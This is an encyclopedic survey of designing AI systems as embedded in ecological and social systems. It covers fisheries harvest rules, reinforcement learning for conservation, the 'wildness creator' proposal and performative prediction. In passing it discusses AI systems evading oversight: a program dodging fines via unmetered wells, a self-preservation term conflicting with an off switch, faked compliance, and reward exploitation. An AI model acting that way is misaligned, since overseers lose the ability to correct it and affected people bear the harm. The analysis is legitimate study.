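# AI systems designed as parts of the ecological and social systems they act on

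## What it means for an AI system to be part of its environment

Most theories of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a system that acts on the world from outside it. Some researchers, scattered across machine learning, neuroscience, ecology and AI safety, propose designing AI systems as parts of the ecological and social systems they act on. Such a system changes its surroundings, changes in response to them, and may need them to keep running. Several of these researchers call such systems "embedded", but they mean different things by the word, and those meanings have different implications.

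### The agent outside its environment

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent takes an action, such as opening a valve, and receives an observation, such as a reading from a gauge. A policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train the system to increase or reduce. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the total reward over time. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after each action and learns by trial and error to make the total as large as possible.

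*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, the observations are mostly sensor readings, and the reward is the rate at which the chemical forms. The chapter treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, even though they are inside its body. The calculation of the reward is also part of the environment, because the reward defines the task.

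The boundary between agent and environment is a modelling choice. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that both are, mathematically, rules that turn a history of exchanges into the next signal, so swapping actions with observations turns each into the other. The agent is the one that someone has given an objective.

Models that separate an agent from its environment often also assume that only observations and actions cross the boundary between them. Under this assumption, which Yudkowsky (2016) describes in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, nothing in the environment can destroy the agent or alter how it processes information. The assumption fails for a person who eats a psychedelic mushroom and for a robot that drops an anvil on its own head.

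An external optimiser is a system designed on the assumption that it pursues a fixed objective and that nothing it changes affects it in return. It may still model the consequences of its actions. A bioreactor's controller, for example, has to learn how stirring changes the vat. But the design leaves out how the changed environment could affect the system's own machinery, training data or objective.

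### Four senses of "embedded"

In the most abstract sense, the computational one, an AI system is part of its environment because it runs inside the world it models. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as a small program that the environment runs. The paper compares such an environment to Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. An agent made of such cells always has less capacity than the grid around it, however large its designers make it, so it cannot store a complete model of its world. Under the paper's proposed objective, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) had earlier surveyed the problems that such agents pose for theories of rational choice.

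A system is causally embedded when its outputs alter the data it later receives. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds this wherever people react to predictions, such as those made by credit scores, election polls, recommendations and chatbots. Their reactions can confirm a prediction, as when users click on what a recommender ranks highly, or undermine it, as when drivers follow a traffic forecast and jam the road it recommended. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds a slower loop, in which text written by AI models, including its errors, enters public collections and then the training data of later models.

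An AI system is part of its environment in the dependent sense if it relies on its surroundings to operate. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines this dependence by degree. An agent is sensitive to a part of the environment if that part can change how the agent's sensors, policy or actuators work. For example, a simulated agent might have to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. An agent is mortal if it can enter a state in which its sensors, policy and actuators no longer work and from which nothing resets it. Most simulated agents are not mortal, because the simulation restarts them after each failure.

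An AI system is institutionally embedded when other parties' rules and sanctions bind it. For example, it may have a spending limit, undergo inspections, or be excluded from a group of agents for breaking an agreement. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proposal to evaluate whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair can keep AI agents from exhausting shared computing power or memory.

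### An invented example: water in a river valley

Suppose a river supplies several hundred farms, and a program sets each farm's water allowance for the season. This example and all the numbers below are invented.

The program, built as an external optimiser, learns from ten years of records on river flow, soil moisture, crops and water requests. It forecasts how much water the farms will request and allots that amount. It is designed to minimise the gap between allotment and request while leaving a legal minimum in the river. The designers treat the records as a fixed account of how the valley behaves. Oversight consists of one inspection before launch and an engineer who watches the forecast error and can switch the program off.

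Adding computational embedding means that the program runs on one computer in the water office, which is too small to hold a complete model of the aquifer, the weather and the decisions of several hundred households. The program has to keep a coarse summary and revise it as the valley changes, using a continuing stream of data instead of a fixed archive. Its objective stays the same. Oversight gets harder because the version running in August is no longer the one the office approved in March, so the office has to test the program again or examine how it updates. The program may also have to forecast its own future allotments, since they are among the facts about the valley.

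When a program is causally embedded, its data partly reflect its own earlier decisions. Suppose the farms request 60 million cubic metres of water whatever the program does, plus half a cubic metre for every cubic metre allotted, because larger allotments lead farmers to plant more crops. An allotment of 100 million then produces requests of 60 + 50 = 110 million. Retrained on that figure, the program allots 110 million and the farms request 115 million; it then allots 115 million and they request 117.5 million. Both figures approach 120 million. The gap between allotment and request shrinks from 10 million to 5 million to 2.5 million, so the program improves every year by the engineer's measure, while the valley eventually draws about a fifth more water than at the start.

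The designers could have the program represent this response. Hardt proves that, in models of this form, two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both the fixed part and the strength of the reaction. Here the allotment rose by 10 and then by 5, so the reaction is one half, and subtracting half of 100 from 110 leaves the fixed 60. But a program with these two numbers and the old objective would allot 120 at once, the amount at which requests equal allotments. To protect the river, the designers must also change the objective, for instance by adding a charge for every cubic metre withdrawn. The engineer needs a comparison group, such as a few farms whose allowances the program does not set. The program may also change the standard by which people judge it, since farmers who have planted for 120 will call a return to 100 a failure. Großmann calls this change in people's preferences performative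 target shift.

The program becomes dependent on the river and the farms if a small hydroelectric plant on the river powers its computer and gauges, and the farms' fees pay for repairs. It now needs data on its own gauges, because a low reading may mean a dry river or a broken instrument. If its objective stays the same, the dependence has no effect on the allotments. If the designers add a term that rewards continued operation, the program will favor allotments that keep water flowing through the turbine, but a wetland further downstream could still dry out. The term also conflicts with oversight, because the engineer's off switch ends operation too. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that the motive they want to build into agents includes self-preservation.

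Finally, the farmers form an association that caps withdrawals, reads meters, hears appeals and can suspend the program. The program's data now include appeals and fines, and its objective treats the cap as a hard limit and the fines as costs. Oversight passes from one engineer to the people who use the water. The meters are the weak point, because if fines depend on metered withdrawals, the program can reduce the fines by steering farms towards unmetered wells. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives a general version of this problem from a mathematical model of human and AI populations. When evaluation is imperfect, penalties favour real compliance only within a certain range, because weak penalties do not deter and very strong ones make evasion or the appearance of compliance more advantageous than real compliance.

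### Embedded systems that still optimise

A deployed system is causally embedded in its environment whether or not its designers intend it to be. When people act on its outputs, they change the environment and, to some degree, the data the system later receives. This effect is slight for a rain forecast and large for a recommender. Designers choose whether the system represents this influence and how it may use it.

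Giving a system a model of its own influence does not automatically make it safer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, observe that learning algorithms commonly assume they have no influence on the world, and try to stop systems from exploiting that influence to score better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes designers who deliberately give a system an incorrect causal model so that it has no incentive to influence people. In the valley, a program with no model of the farmers' reactions lets water use drift upwards, but it also cannot plan to make the farmers more predictable.

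Embedding an agent in its environment, in any of the four senses, also does not remove optimisation. Lewandowski and colleagues' agent maximises a measure of how far its behaviour keeps growing more complex while staying predictable from its experience. Christov-Moore and colleagues' mortal agent maximises empowerment, its capacity to influence the variety of future states of its environment. Both objectives come from the agent's own situation and do not specify an outside task.

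In an experiment described in *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a simulated body moves through a virtual dish that contains a source of food. A weak force guides the body roughly towards the food, and a very small controller adds its own push. The controller receives no reward and no description of a task. It has a limited lifetime, which runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 lifetimes, with three random starts.

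In the first of three test worlds, selection produced a nearly constant backward push. The push kept the body too slow to turn and, together with the guiding force, held it just inside the feeding region. Shkolnikov had expected the controller to steer, but it didn't use its sensors. A hand-built controller that did steer by its sensors performed better, so selection had found an easily reached solution and missed a better one. He concedes that survival acts as a fitness criterion on the population, although no controller receives it as a signal. A controller this small is poor evidence about how large AI models behave, but it is enough to refute the idea that a system without a written objective, shaped only by its surroundings, is free of optimisation and its side effects.

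### The claim and the doubts about it

Researchers who favour embedded design claim that embedded systems learn differently from external optimisers and that this may make them safer. The first claim has firmer support. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove that idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else can reach forms of cooperation that agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment cannot. The result is theoretical and concerns embedding in the computational sense.

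For safety, the proposals rely mostly on the AI system's dependence on others. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a vulnerable agent whose future options depend on others has reason to keep them capable, and that care can develop from this. They outline a way to test the idea but do not report having tested it. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, train language models on documented cases of how people, living systems and AI capability depend on one another. They reason that a model that has learned that its capability depends on people and the biosphere should favour protecting both, even under pressure to do otherwise.

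Others also hold that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, should extend beyond the single agent. *Aligning what?*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists Richard Ngo, Jan Kulveit, the group Full Stack Alignment, and Emmett Shear with his company Softmax. Softmax uses the term "organic alignment" for alignment that arises when learning agents take on roles in a larger whole they depend on. The entry estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers.

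Lo and Zhao make the most precise objection. In their model, AI systems that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and people help to restore them. Natural selection favours systems that benefit people, but only if people direct their help to those systems. If every AI lineage gains equally, benefiting people puts a lineage at a disadvantage against its competitors. When people target their help below a minimum accuracy, selection does not favour any alignment, even among systems that cannot recover alone. Once systems can recover well enough by themselves, even perfect targeting does not make selection favour alignment. Dependence still protects people in one way under the model's assumptions, since AI that cannot restore itself never drives the human population to zero, because its own numbers fall as people become less able to help.

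In their companion paper, *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), Northen and Wang argue that teaching models that biology is useful to AI may reduce some of the most extreme risks but is unlikely to make the models better stewards of the planet. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports a discouraging result for institutional embedding. It simulated populations of agents that all began as altruists or as enforcers of the rules and then let them drift, and alignment eventually collapsed under both types of constitution tested. Großmann doubts that alignment can be a verifiable property of a system or a group. He argues that aligned agents can form a harmful collective, and that an aligned collective can still do harm once it meets institutions and incentives that change in response to it, so people would have to establish alignment again at each level.

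## Controlling an ecosystem from outside and from within

Fisheries agencies, foresters and water boards controlled ecosystems from outside long before anyone proposed using AI systems to do it. An agency sets a target, such as a yearly catch, and adjusts the lake or the fleet to meet it. Critics say this approach damages the ecosystem and eventually harms the people who rely on it. Some of their criticism concerns control without feedback, which better optimisation could fix. The rest also applies to learning systems, because it concerns what the controller measures and what its objective leaves out.

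### Bateson on purpose

Gregory Bateson, an English anthropologist, applied cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, to people's dealings with nature. *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972) reprinted his lecture on the subject, "Conscious Purpose Versus Nature", and his position paper for a July 1968 conference. His basic model is a steam engine with a governor, a pair of weighted balls that swing further out as the engine speeds up, cutting its fuel. Cause and effect run in a circle, so the engine corrects its own speed. Bateson thought bodies, societies and ecosystems consist of many such circuits linked together.

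An oak wood may hold a thousand species, each of which would multiply exponentially if unchecked. Competition and mutual dependence limit them all. Killing off the thrushes disrupts some of these relationships, and other populations then grow or shrink until something else stops them. The new limit may itself do harm. When only hunger limits a herd, the survivors are half starved and the pasture is overgrazed. Bateson argued that safe regulation responds to an early, harmless signal. For example, people breathe harder because carbon dioxide builds up, well before oxygen runs out, and a diver who learns to ignore the carbon dioxide is in serious danger.

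Purpose interferes with this regulation because the conscious mind can take in only a fraction of what happens in the body and around it, and it favours what is relevant to its aims. Someone who wants D finds out that B leads to C and C leads to D, so they do B. But this chain of causes is usually part of a loop, in which D goes on to affect B and other things respond to C. The person sees only what the position paper calls "arcs of circuits". Bateson's example is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Drinkers still wanted alcohol, bootleggers supplied it, and the police changed to deal with the bootleggers. When repeal came up, the bootleggers, and possibly the police, had an interest in keeping the ban.

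Bateson conceded that people have acted with purpose for a million years or more, but he worried that modern technology, such as pesticides, aircraft and weapons, gives narrow aims the power to upset a whole ecosystem. Organisations narrow these aims further, since a director in the board room is supposed to think only of the company's goals. Bateson described companies, political parties and nations as "self-maximizing entities" made of parts of people. This is close to an external optimiser, although he was writing about human institutions.

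The argument rests mostly on illustrations. Bateson wrote that the effects of consciousness on the rest of the mind were almost unknown, and a manager cannot use his remedies, which include humility, love, art, religion and contact with animals, to work out how many fish to allow. Critics have also objected that describing a society or a forest as self-regulating treats it as one large organism, a comparison that people have long used to defend hierarchy. Guddemi, in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, replies that Bateson's argument requires only loops that amplify change and loops that dampen it, and that for Bateson, where a system ends depends on the observer's purposes. Guddemi finds a similar view in the later work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who describes ecosystems with several stable states and abrupt shifts between them.

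### Command and control

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, criticise how agencies try to make ecosystems predictable. The agencies treat a problem as well bounded, simple and roughly linear, and then control either its causes or the damage. This may succeed for a while, but an ecosystem that managers hold within a narrow range loses resilience, its capacity to absorb a disturbance without shifting into a different state. When the ecosystem then behaves unexpectedly, the agency responds with more control. The agency loses touch with the ecosystem, society comes to depend on the control, and both overlook the ecological change that is building up.

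Common Dreams' *What Is Resilience?* (2013), an opinion piece, points out that a forest that never burns eventually loses the species that can withstand fire. Fire suppression therefore looks successful each year without a fire, even as it leaves the forest less able to recover from the next one.

Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation. They call for incentives that lead to flexible agencies, self-reliant industries and better-informed citizens, and do not expect more regulation to cure the problem. A chapter in the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) calls ecosystems moving targets and concludes that management has to be experimental. Ecologists call this adaptive management, which Lee (1999) defines in *Appraising Adaptive Management* as carrying out policies as experiments.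 An agency that works this way resembles a reinforcement learner because it acts partly to learn how the ecosystem will respond.

It is harder to judge how well the evidence supports the theory. *The Pathology of Command and Control*, a later synthesis, finds that even the works that popularized the theory stated it informally and inconsistently, which makes it difficult to test. A small calculation can at least show one way steady control produces a collapse.

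### One fishery under two rules

Suppose a lake holds N tonnes of fish at the start of the year. Over the year the stock grows by rN(1 − N/K) tonnes, where r is the growth rate of a very small population and K is the largest stock the lake can support. If r is 0.4 and K is 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by only 36 tonnes because there are few fish to breed, and a stock of 900 tonnes also grows by 36 because the fish run short of food. Growth peaks when the stock is half of K, or 500 tonnes. It is then 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 tonnes a year, which is the largest annual catch the lake can sustain.

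A manager could obtain that catch with a fixed quota of 100 tonnes, or with a proportional rule that lets the fleet take one fifth of whatever stock there is. At 500 tonnes both allow a catch of 100. Now suppose a disease cuts the stock to 450 tonnes, which grows by 0.4 × 450 × 0.55 = 99 tonnes. Under the fixed quota the fleet takes 100 and the stock falls to 449. Under the proportional rule the fleet takes 90 and the stock rises to 459. Repeating the calculation year after year gives these figures, in tonnes:

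| Years after the disease | Stock, fixed quota | Catch, fixed quota | Stock, proportional rule | Catch, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 100 | 450 | 90 |
| 10 | 438 | 100 | 494 | 99 |
| 20 | 418 | 100 | 499 | 100 |
| 40 | 282 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 47 | 18 | 25 at most | 500 | 100 |

The fixed quota fails because growth is below 100 tonnes on both sides of the peak. If x is the stock's distance from 500, growth equals 100 − 0.0004x². Under the quota, a stock above 500 falls back to 500, while a stock below 500 keeps falling, slowly at first and then quickly. For 47 years the fleet lands exactly 100 tonnes, so an agency that tracked only the catch would have no warning.

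Bateson remarked that a system keeps one variable constant by changing others. The fixed quota keeps the catch constant, so the fish stock takes the full effect of every shock. Under the proportional rule, the catch varies and the stock recovers.

### Would a good optimiser make this mistake?

An advocate of optimisation can accept all of this, because someone who wanted the largest total catch and expected an occasional disease would not choose the fixed quota. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, cite a 1979 result for populations whose growth varies at random. The best policy is to keep the stock at its most productive level, adjusted for how much less a later catch is worth. The fleet takes everything above that level and nothing when the stock is below it. This is called constant escapement, because the same amount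 of fish escapes the fleet each year.

In the lake, constant escapement responds even more strongly than the proportional rule. The diseased stock grows from 450 to 549 tonnes, the fleet takes 49, and the stock is back at 500 after one year. The fleet forgoes 51 tonnes in that one season, compared with about 53 tonnes over many years under the proportional rule. The optimal policy here uses feedback, so the example is a case against control without feedback. The opinion piece in Common Dreams similarly attributes most losses of resilience to narrow optimisation that overlooks feedback from other scales. This criticism would not apply to an optimiser that took that feedback into account.

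But the lake is an easy case, because one number describes the whole ecosystem, the manager can measure that number, and the growth equation is correct. The critics' argument is stronger when the controller has to learn how the ecosystem responds, sees only part of it, or has an objective that leaves out something people care about.

### Harvest rules learned by trial and error

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could find a good policy without the growth equation. They trained a neural network on a simulated fishery, where it observed the stock, set a quota and received the value of the catch as its reward. Over 100 simulated runs, the trained network earned a total reward indistinguishable from that of constant escapement, the optimal policy. The network left slightly more fish in the water than the optimum, mainly when the stock was large, which was rare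 in the simulation.

They then used the network to calculate quotas for Argentine hake from the estimated stocks of 1986 to 2014. The stock fell sharply in this period, while the catch fell only in proportion. The network's quotas were much lower than the real catch for most of the period and would have closed the fishery once the stock was depleted. No one can know whether the hake would have recovered under these quotas, but the history suggests that reducing the catch in proportion to the stock may not be enough to save it. In the invented lake, a fleet that took 40 per cent or more of the stock every year would eventually empty the lake, even though its catch would fall whenever the stock did.

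Another of their simulations models an ecosystem with a tipping point. The environment gradually gets worse, and past a threshold the ecosystem drops abruptly into a degraded state. To restore it, a manager has to improve the environment well beyond the point at which the ecosystem collapsed. Conservation effort slows or reverses the decline, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort, and the reward is the benefit people get from the ecosystem minus this cost. The comparison policy exactly offsets each year's decline. This left the ecosystem close to the threshold, and random fluctuations eventually pushed it across in most runs. The learned policy spent far more at the start, moved the ecosystem further from the threshold and overtook the comparison policy by about the 200th step.

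In 3 of the 100 runs, though, the ecosystem degraded so far that the learned policy stopped spending on it. The policy was still using feedback about the ecosystem's state. When the reward subtracts the cost of rescue from the benefits of recovery, abandoning a badly damaged ecosystem can score higher than saving it. Anyone who thinks an ecosystem is worth saving at a loss would have to change the reward.

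In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024, revised July 2025), Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues simulated a more realistic population. They modelled walleye, a freshwater fish that managers in Alberta, Canada, protect in about 30 lakes by limiting the catch. Their model tracks 20 age classes. In most years the number of young fish varies moderately, but each year has a 1 in 40 chance of producing a generation 10 to 30 times the usual size. The manager never sees the full population and relies on a survey with a random error of about 10 per cent.

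They compared five harvest rules. One takes a constant share of the stock every year, like the proportional rule in the lake. The Canadian government's default precautionary rule stops fishing when the stock is low and raises the share as it recovers. They also used a version of the precautionary rule with numerically optimised thresholds. The other two were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One network received only the surveyed weight of the whole stock, and the other also received the average weight of a fish. They scored each rule on total catch, on a measure that favours steady catches, and on the catch of large "trophy" fish. The average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each were:

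| Harvest rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Optimised precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Scores in different columns use different scales. Within a column, they varied between simulations by roughly 20 to 26 points for total and steady catch and by 7 to 13 points for trophy fish. A constant share therefore did about as well as a neural network for total and steady catch, and the optimised precautionary rule had the highest average for total catch. Trophy fish was the only goal with a clear winner, the network that also received average weight as an input, which scored about 30 per cent above the next best rule. It stopped fishing after an unusually large generation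 hatched, waited until those fish were about 8 to 15 years old and then caught up to three quarters of the stock in a burst.

These results partly contradict Bateson, because a controller can reach its objective with a very partial view. A manager who sees only the total weight of fish can't tell many small fish from a few large ones. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues expected the additional measurement to help with every goal, but it made no difference to total catch or steady catch. However, the score includes only the fish that people catch, and the simulated lake contains only walleye, so the experiment can't show how a long closure followed by a burst of fishing would affect the animals that eat walleye or the ones walleye eat. Bateson expected a purposeful manager to miss those effects.

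### When the model is wrong

Algorithms like these are called "model-free" because they don't receive an equation for the population, but they still learn inside a simulator built from such equations. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues think that model-free learning can handle uncertainty about an ecosystem if simulations of the possible mechanisms are available. If the true mechanism is missing from the simulations, the learned policy may fail.

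In the lake example, feedback can absorb much of the managers' error. If they believed that r was 0.5 when it was really 0.4, they would set the fixed quota at 125 tonnes or the proportional catch at 25 per cent. The quota exceeds the stock's maximum growth, so it would empty the lake from any starting stock. The 25 per cent share would lead to a stable stock of 375 tonnes and a catch of almost 94 tonnes, only 6 per cent below the best possible. Measurement errors do even less damage. If every survey overestimates the stock by 10 per cent, a fleet that means to take 20 per cent takes 22 per cent, and the catch settles at 99 tonnes.

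A lasting change in the lake is more dangerous. If warmer water reduces r to 0.2, a fleet that takes 20 per cent every year will slowly empty the lake, because the rule is still based on the old growth rate. Leaving 500 tonnes in the water each year would still work, with a catch of 50 tonnes. But that policy fails if pollution halves K, the stock that the lake can support. The population then never rises above 500 tonnes, and the fishery stays closed for good even though it could sustain a catch of 50 tonnes. Both rules adjust the catch to the stock, but to cope with either change, a manager would also have to notice that the rule no longer suits the lake.

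The published experiments provide little evidence about this kind of error. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues optimised and scored their rules on the same simulated population, so the scores measure how well each rule suits that population. The hake quotas are based on data from a real stock, but no one fished by them. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues suggest training in a wider range of simulated conditions. They also ask whether anyone can be confident that an opaque network will generalise to new situations, and what would happen if its objective unexpectedly caused damage.

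Adaptive management can also correct a wrong model by continuing to learn from the real ecosystem, but real ecosystems produce data slowly. The walleye networks trained on 6 million simulated years, which took under two hours on a commercial graphics processor. A real lake provides only one year of data per year, and managers cannot restart an experiment that has destroyed the lake's fish.

### A machine to keep places wild

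Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017), in *Designing Autonomy*, consider the management of wild places, which, unlike a fishery, have no obvious quantity to maximise. They observe that keeping places wild takes more and more human work, and that several projects already use partly automated devices to sow seeds or eradicate invasive species. They ask whether a deep-learning system could sustain "the autonomy of nonhuman ecological processes" at chosen sites without direct human intervention.

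Their answer is a conceptual design called a "wildness creator". According to the definition quoted in *Designing Autonomy*, a commentary from Inhabiting the Anthropocene, the system would control physical infrastructure that can sense the environment, alter it and interact with organisms. It would strengthen nonhuman influences, counter every form of human influence, and learn for itself which strategies worked best. On a wetland, for instance, it might detect fertiliser in a stream and divert the water, or find an introduced weed and remove it. According to the commentary, the design is far beyond any existing autonomous system.

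It is hard to specify what the wildness creator should preserve. A driverless car has a clear goal, reaching its destination, and clear limits, such as staying on the road. According to *Inhabiting the Anthropocene*, the wildness creator has neither. If one species becomes far more common than the others, it is unclear whether the system may cull it or reduce its fertility. Conservation biologists have good arguments for protecting rare species, keeping common species abundant, maintaining a particular ecological community and securing the benefits that people get from nature. These goals can require opposite actions at the same time.

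Each way of scoring autonomy also seems to lose what made autonomy attractive. A system rewarded for keeping the site close to a historical record will resist changes that the organisms themselves produce, suppressing the variation that Holling and Meffe want managers to keep. A system rewarded for intervening as little as possible can get a perfect score by doing nothing while a weed takes over. Rewarding variety or surprise would give the system a reason to cause disturbances. Minimising human influence requires an estimate of what the place would be like without people, which no one can observe because people have already changed the climate.

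Suppose the lake were a reserve with no fishing and a disease killed half its fish. Restocking would restore the usual population but override a natural process, while waiting would respect the process at the risk of losing the population. *From dingoes to AI* (Roudavski and Brock, 2025) mentions a real case of this choice at Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve, where managers allowed animals in a rewilded area to starve. The choice would have to be settled before a learning system could begin, and ecological data can't settle it.

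The organisms in a managed site might also evolve in response to the wildness creator. Fish populations already evolve under fishing, with changes in size and age at maturity. Inhabiting the Anthropocene argues that species would evolve in response to the wildness creator while it adapted to them, and that some could evolve ways to make it alter the site in their favour. For example, a plant that happened to set off the watering system would leave more offspring than its neighbours. The wildness creator would then be shaping evolution, although its purpose was to minimise interference.

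In *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, Victor Galaz and A. M. Mouazen replied to the proposal by calling for the algorithms to be open to inspection. They also point out that choosing among conservation goals is a decision about values. If engineers have to decide which species a reserve will favour, that decision becomes part of the system's code and training, and the people affected can't contest it unless they can see it. Publishing the code would only partly help, because a deep-learning system develops its strategies during training and the code does not list them. Outsiders would also need records of what the system did and some way to test what it would do next.

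Cantrell's later work makes this demand harder to satisfy. *Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023) explains that places made by such a machine would be wild in the sense that people have no model for understanding them. By this definition, a marsh would not be wild if an inspector fully understood the system's plan for it. The definition also provides no way to tell a thriving but unfamiliar ecosystem from a badly managed one.

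### Is the curator part of the place?

The wildness creator is embedded in the causal sense because its actions change the soil, water and organisms that its sensors later record, and it learns from those records. It is also embedded in the computational sense because any computer at the site is far simpler than the ecosystem around it.

The AI system does not depend on the site it looks after. Its definition does not tie its power, repairs or sensors to the site's health, so it could keep running even if everything living there died. A designer could make it depend on the site, perhaps by powering it from the site's plant growth. But the system would then have a reason to favour plants that yield power rather than leave nature alone.

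The wildness creator is not embedded institutionally either. The proposal aims to avoid direct human intervention, which removes the people who would notice mistakes and overrule the system from day to day. Galaz and Mouazen's demand for transparency would restore some of that oversight. The instruction to counter all forms of human influence is also puzzling. People would build the wildness creator and choose its objective, so it is a human influence on the site, and probably the largest one. The instruction makes sense only if the machine is exempt from it. That exemption treats the machine as an external optimiser, even though it keeps learning from the landscape it has changed.

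Zhang and Cantrell picture many machines of different sizes instead of a single curator. These range from robotic arms that tend plants to floodgates that redirect water, and they work together with weather models and sensor networks. Each would have its own objective, and the machines, plants, animals and people would strengthen, weaken or cancel one another's effects. Landscape architects would take part by designing the interfaces. This account describes a machine as one participant among others much better than the wildness creator does, but without the promise to preserve anything in particular. When the result goes beyond what any participant intended, it is unclear who could say that it had gone wrong, or which machine to correct.

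Roudavski and Brock give other species a larger part in deciding. They suggest that people designing artificial nesting hollows for birds treat the trees as designers and the birds as clients, because trees and microorganisms already produce hollows where birds successfully raise their young. A designer can then measure whether birds breed in the artificial hollows, though people still choose which birds to build for.

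### Systems in use

In 2023 Zhang and Cantrell doubted that anyone was yet creating wild places in the way they describe. In the closest research they report, scientists at the University of Virginia trained a reinforcement learning system on a simulation of storm drains based on a site in Norfolk, Virginia. The system controls valves on two ponds, using the water depths, the current flooding and the next day's forecasts of rain and tide. It is rewarded for preventing floods and keeping the ponds at a target level.

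The system learned to release water in small amounts after a storm by repeatedly opening and closing the valves. This caused minor floods downstream but kept the total volume under a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell welcome this as an unexpected strategy that works with the frequency of floods rather than their volume. A downstream resident might call it a fault in the reward, which allowed many small floods as long as the total volume stayed low. Zhang and Cantrell also imagine training a system to flood parts of a city deliberately to create new habitats. The city's residents would presumably want a say in which parts are flooded.

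Most of the systems operating in the field control water, and people choose their objectives. In Florida, a regional agency founded in 1949 regulates the water of the Everglades, a wetland of about 6,000 square kilometres, through canals, gates, pumps and spillways. It uses simulation models and a network of monitoring stations that report continuously. Some cities have fitted storm drains with valves that respond to conditions in real time. These are all feedback systems in the engineering sense, and they work for the quantities they measure.

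Automated barriers protect Venice from floods, but Roudavski and Brock report that they also disrupt the build-up of sediment that the coastal wetlands need. A controller that responds only to the water level will cause this disruption however accurately it predicts the tide. Its designers could make it measure the wetlands too, but they would then have to decide how much flooding in the city to accept to preserve a hectare of marsh.

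## Learning from data that the system has changed

The networks that learned harvest rules did so in simulators whose equations stayed the same however the networks acted. Systems that predict people's behavior rarely train in such a fixed environment, because their operators keep retraining them on data from people who have already reacted to them. Since 2020, researchers have worked out much of the mathematics of this feedback loop, but they have measured little of it on real platforms.

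### Why learning theory assumes fixed data

In supervised learning, a model learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, for instance by squaring the difference between prediction and outcome, and training picks the model with the lowest average loss. This works if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, meaning the same mix of cases and outcomes. The average loss on a large sample is then close to the average loss on new cases, and more data brings the two closer. The assumption is safe when predictions barely affect the outcome, as with rain forecasts.

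Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can allow for its own effect and still be correct. For example, if voters like to back a winner, a candidate's share of the vote might be 40 per cent plus three tenths of the share that a poll predicts. A published forecast of 50 per cent would then produce 55 per cent and be wrong, but a forecast of 57 per cent would produce about 57 per cent. Such a forecast always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Machine learning developed without this work and kept the assumption that predictions do not affect the data.

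### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with those parameters. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). Ordinary learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

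A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced returns the same model. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two can differ, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. A forecast of 0.75 makes the probability 0.75, so the forecast is right and retraining returns it. A forecast of 0.83 makes the probability only 0.77, so the forecast is too high. But its average squared error is lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

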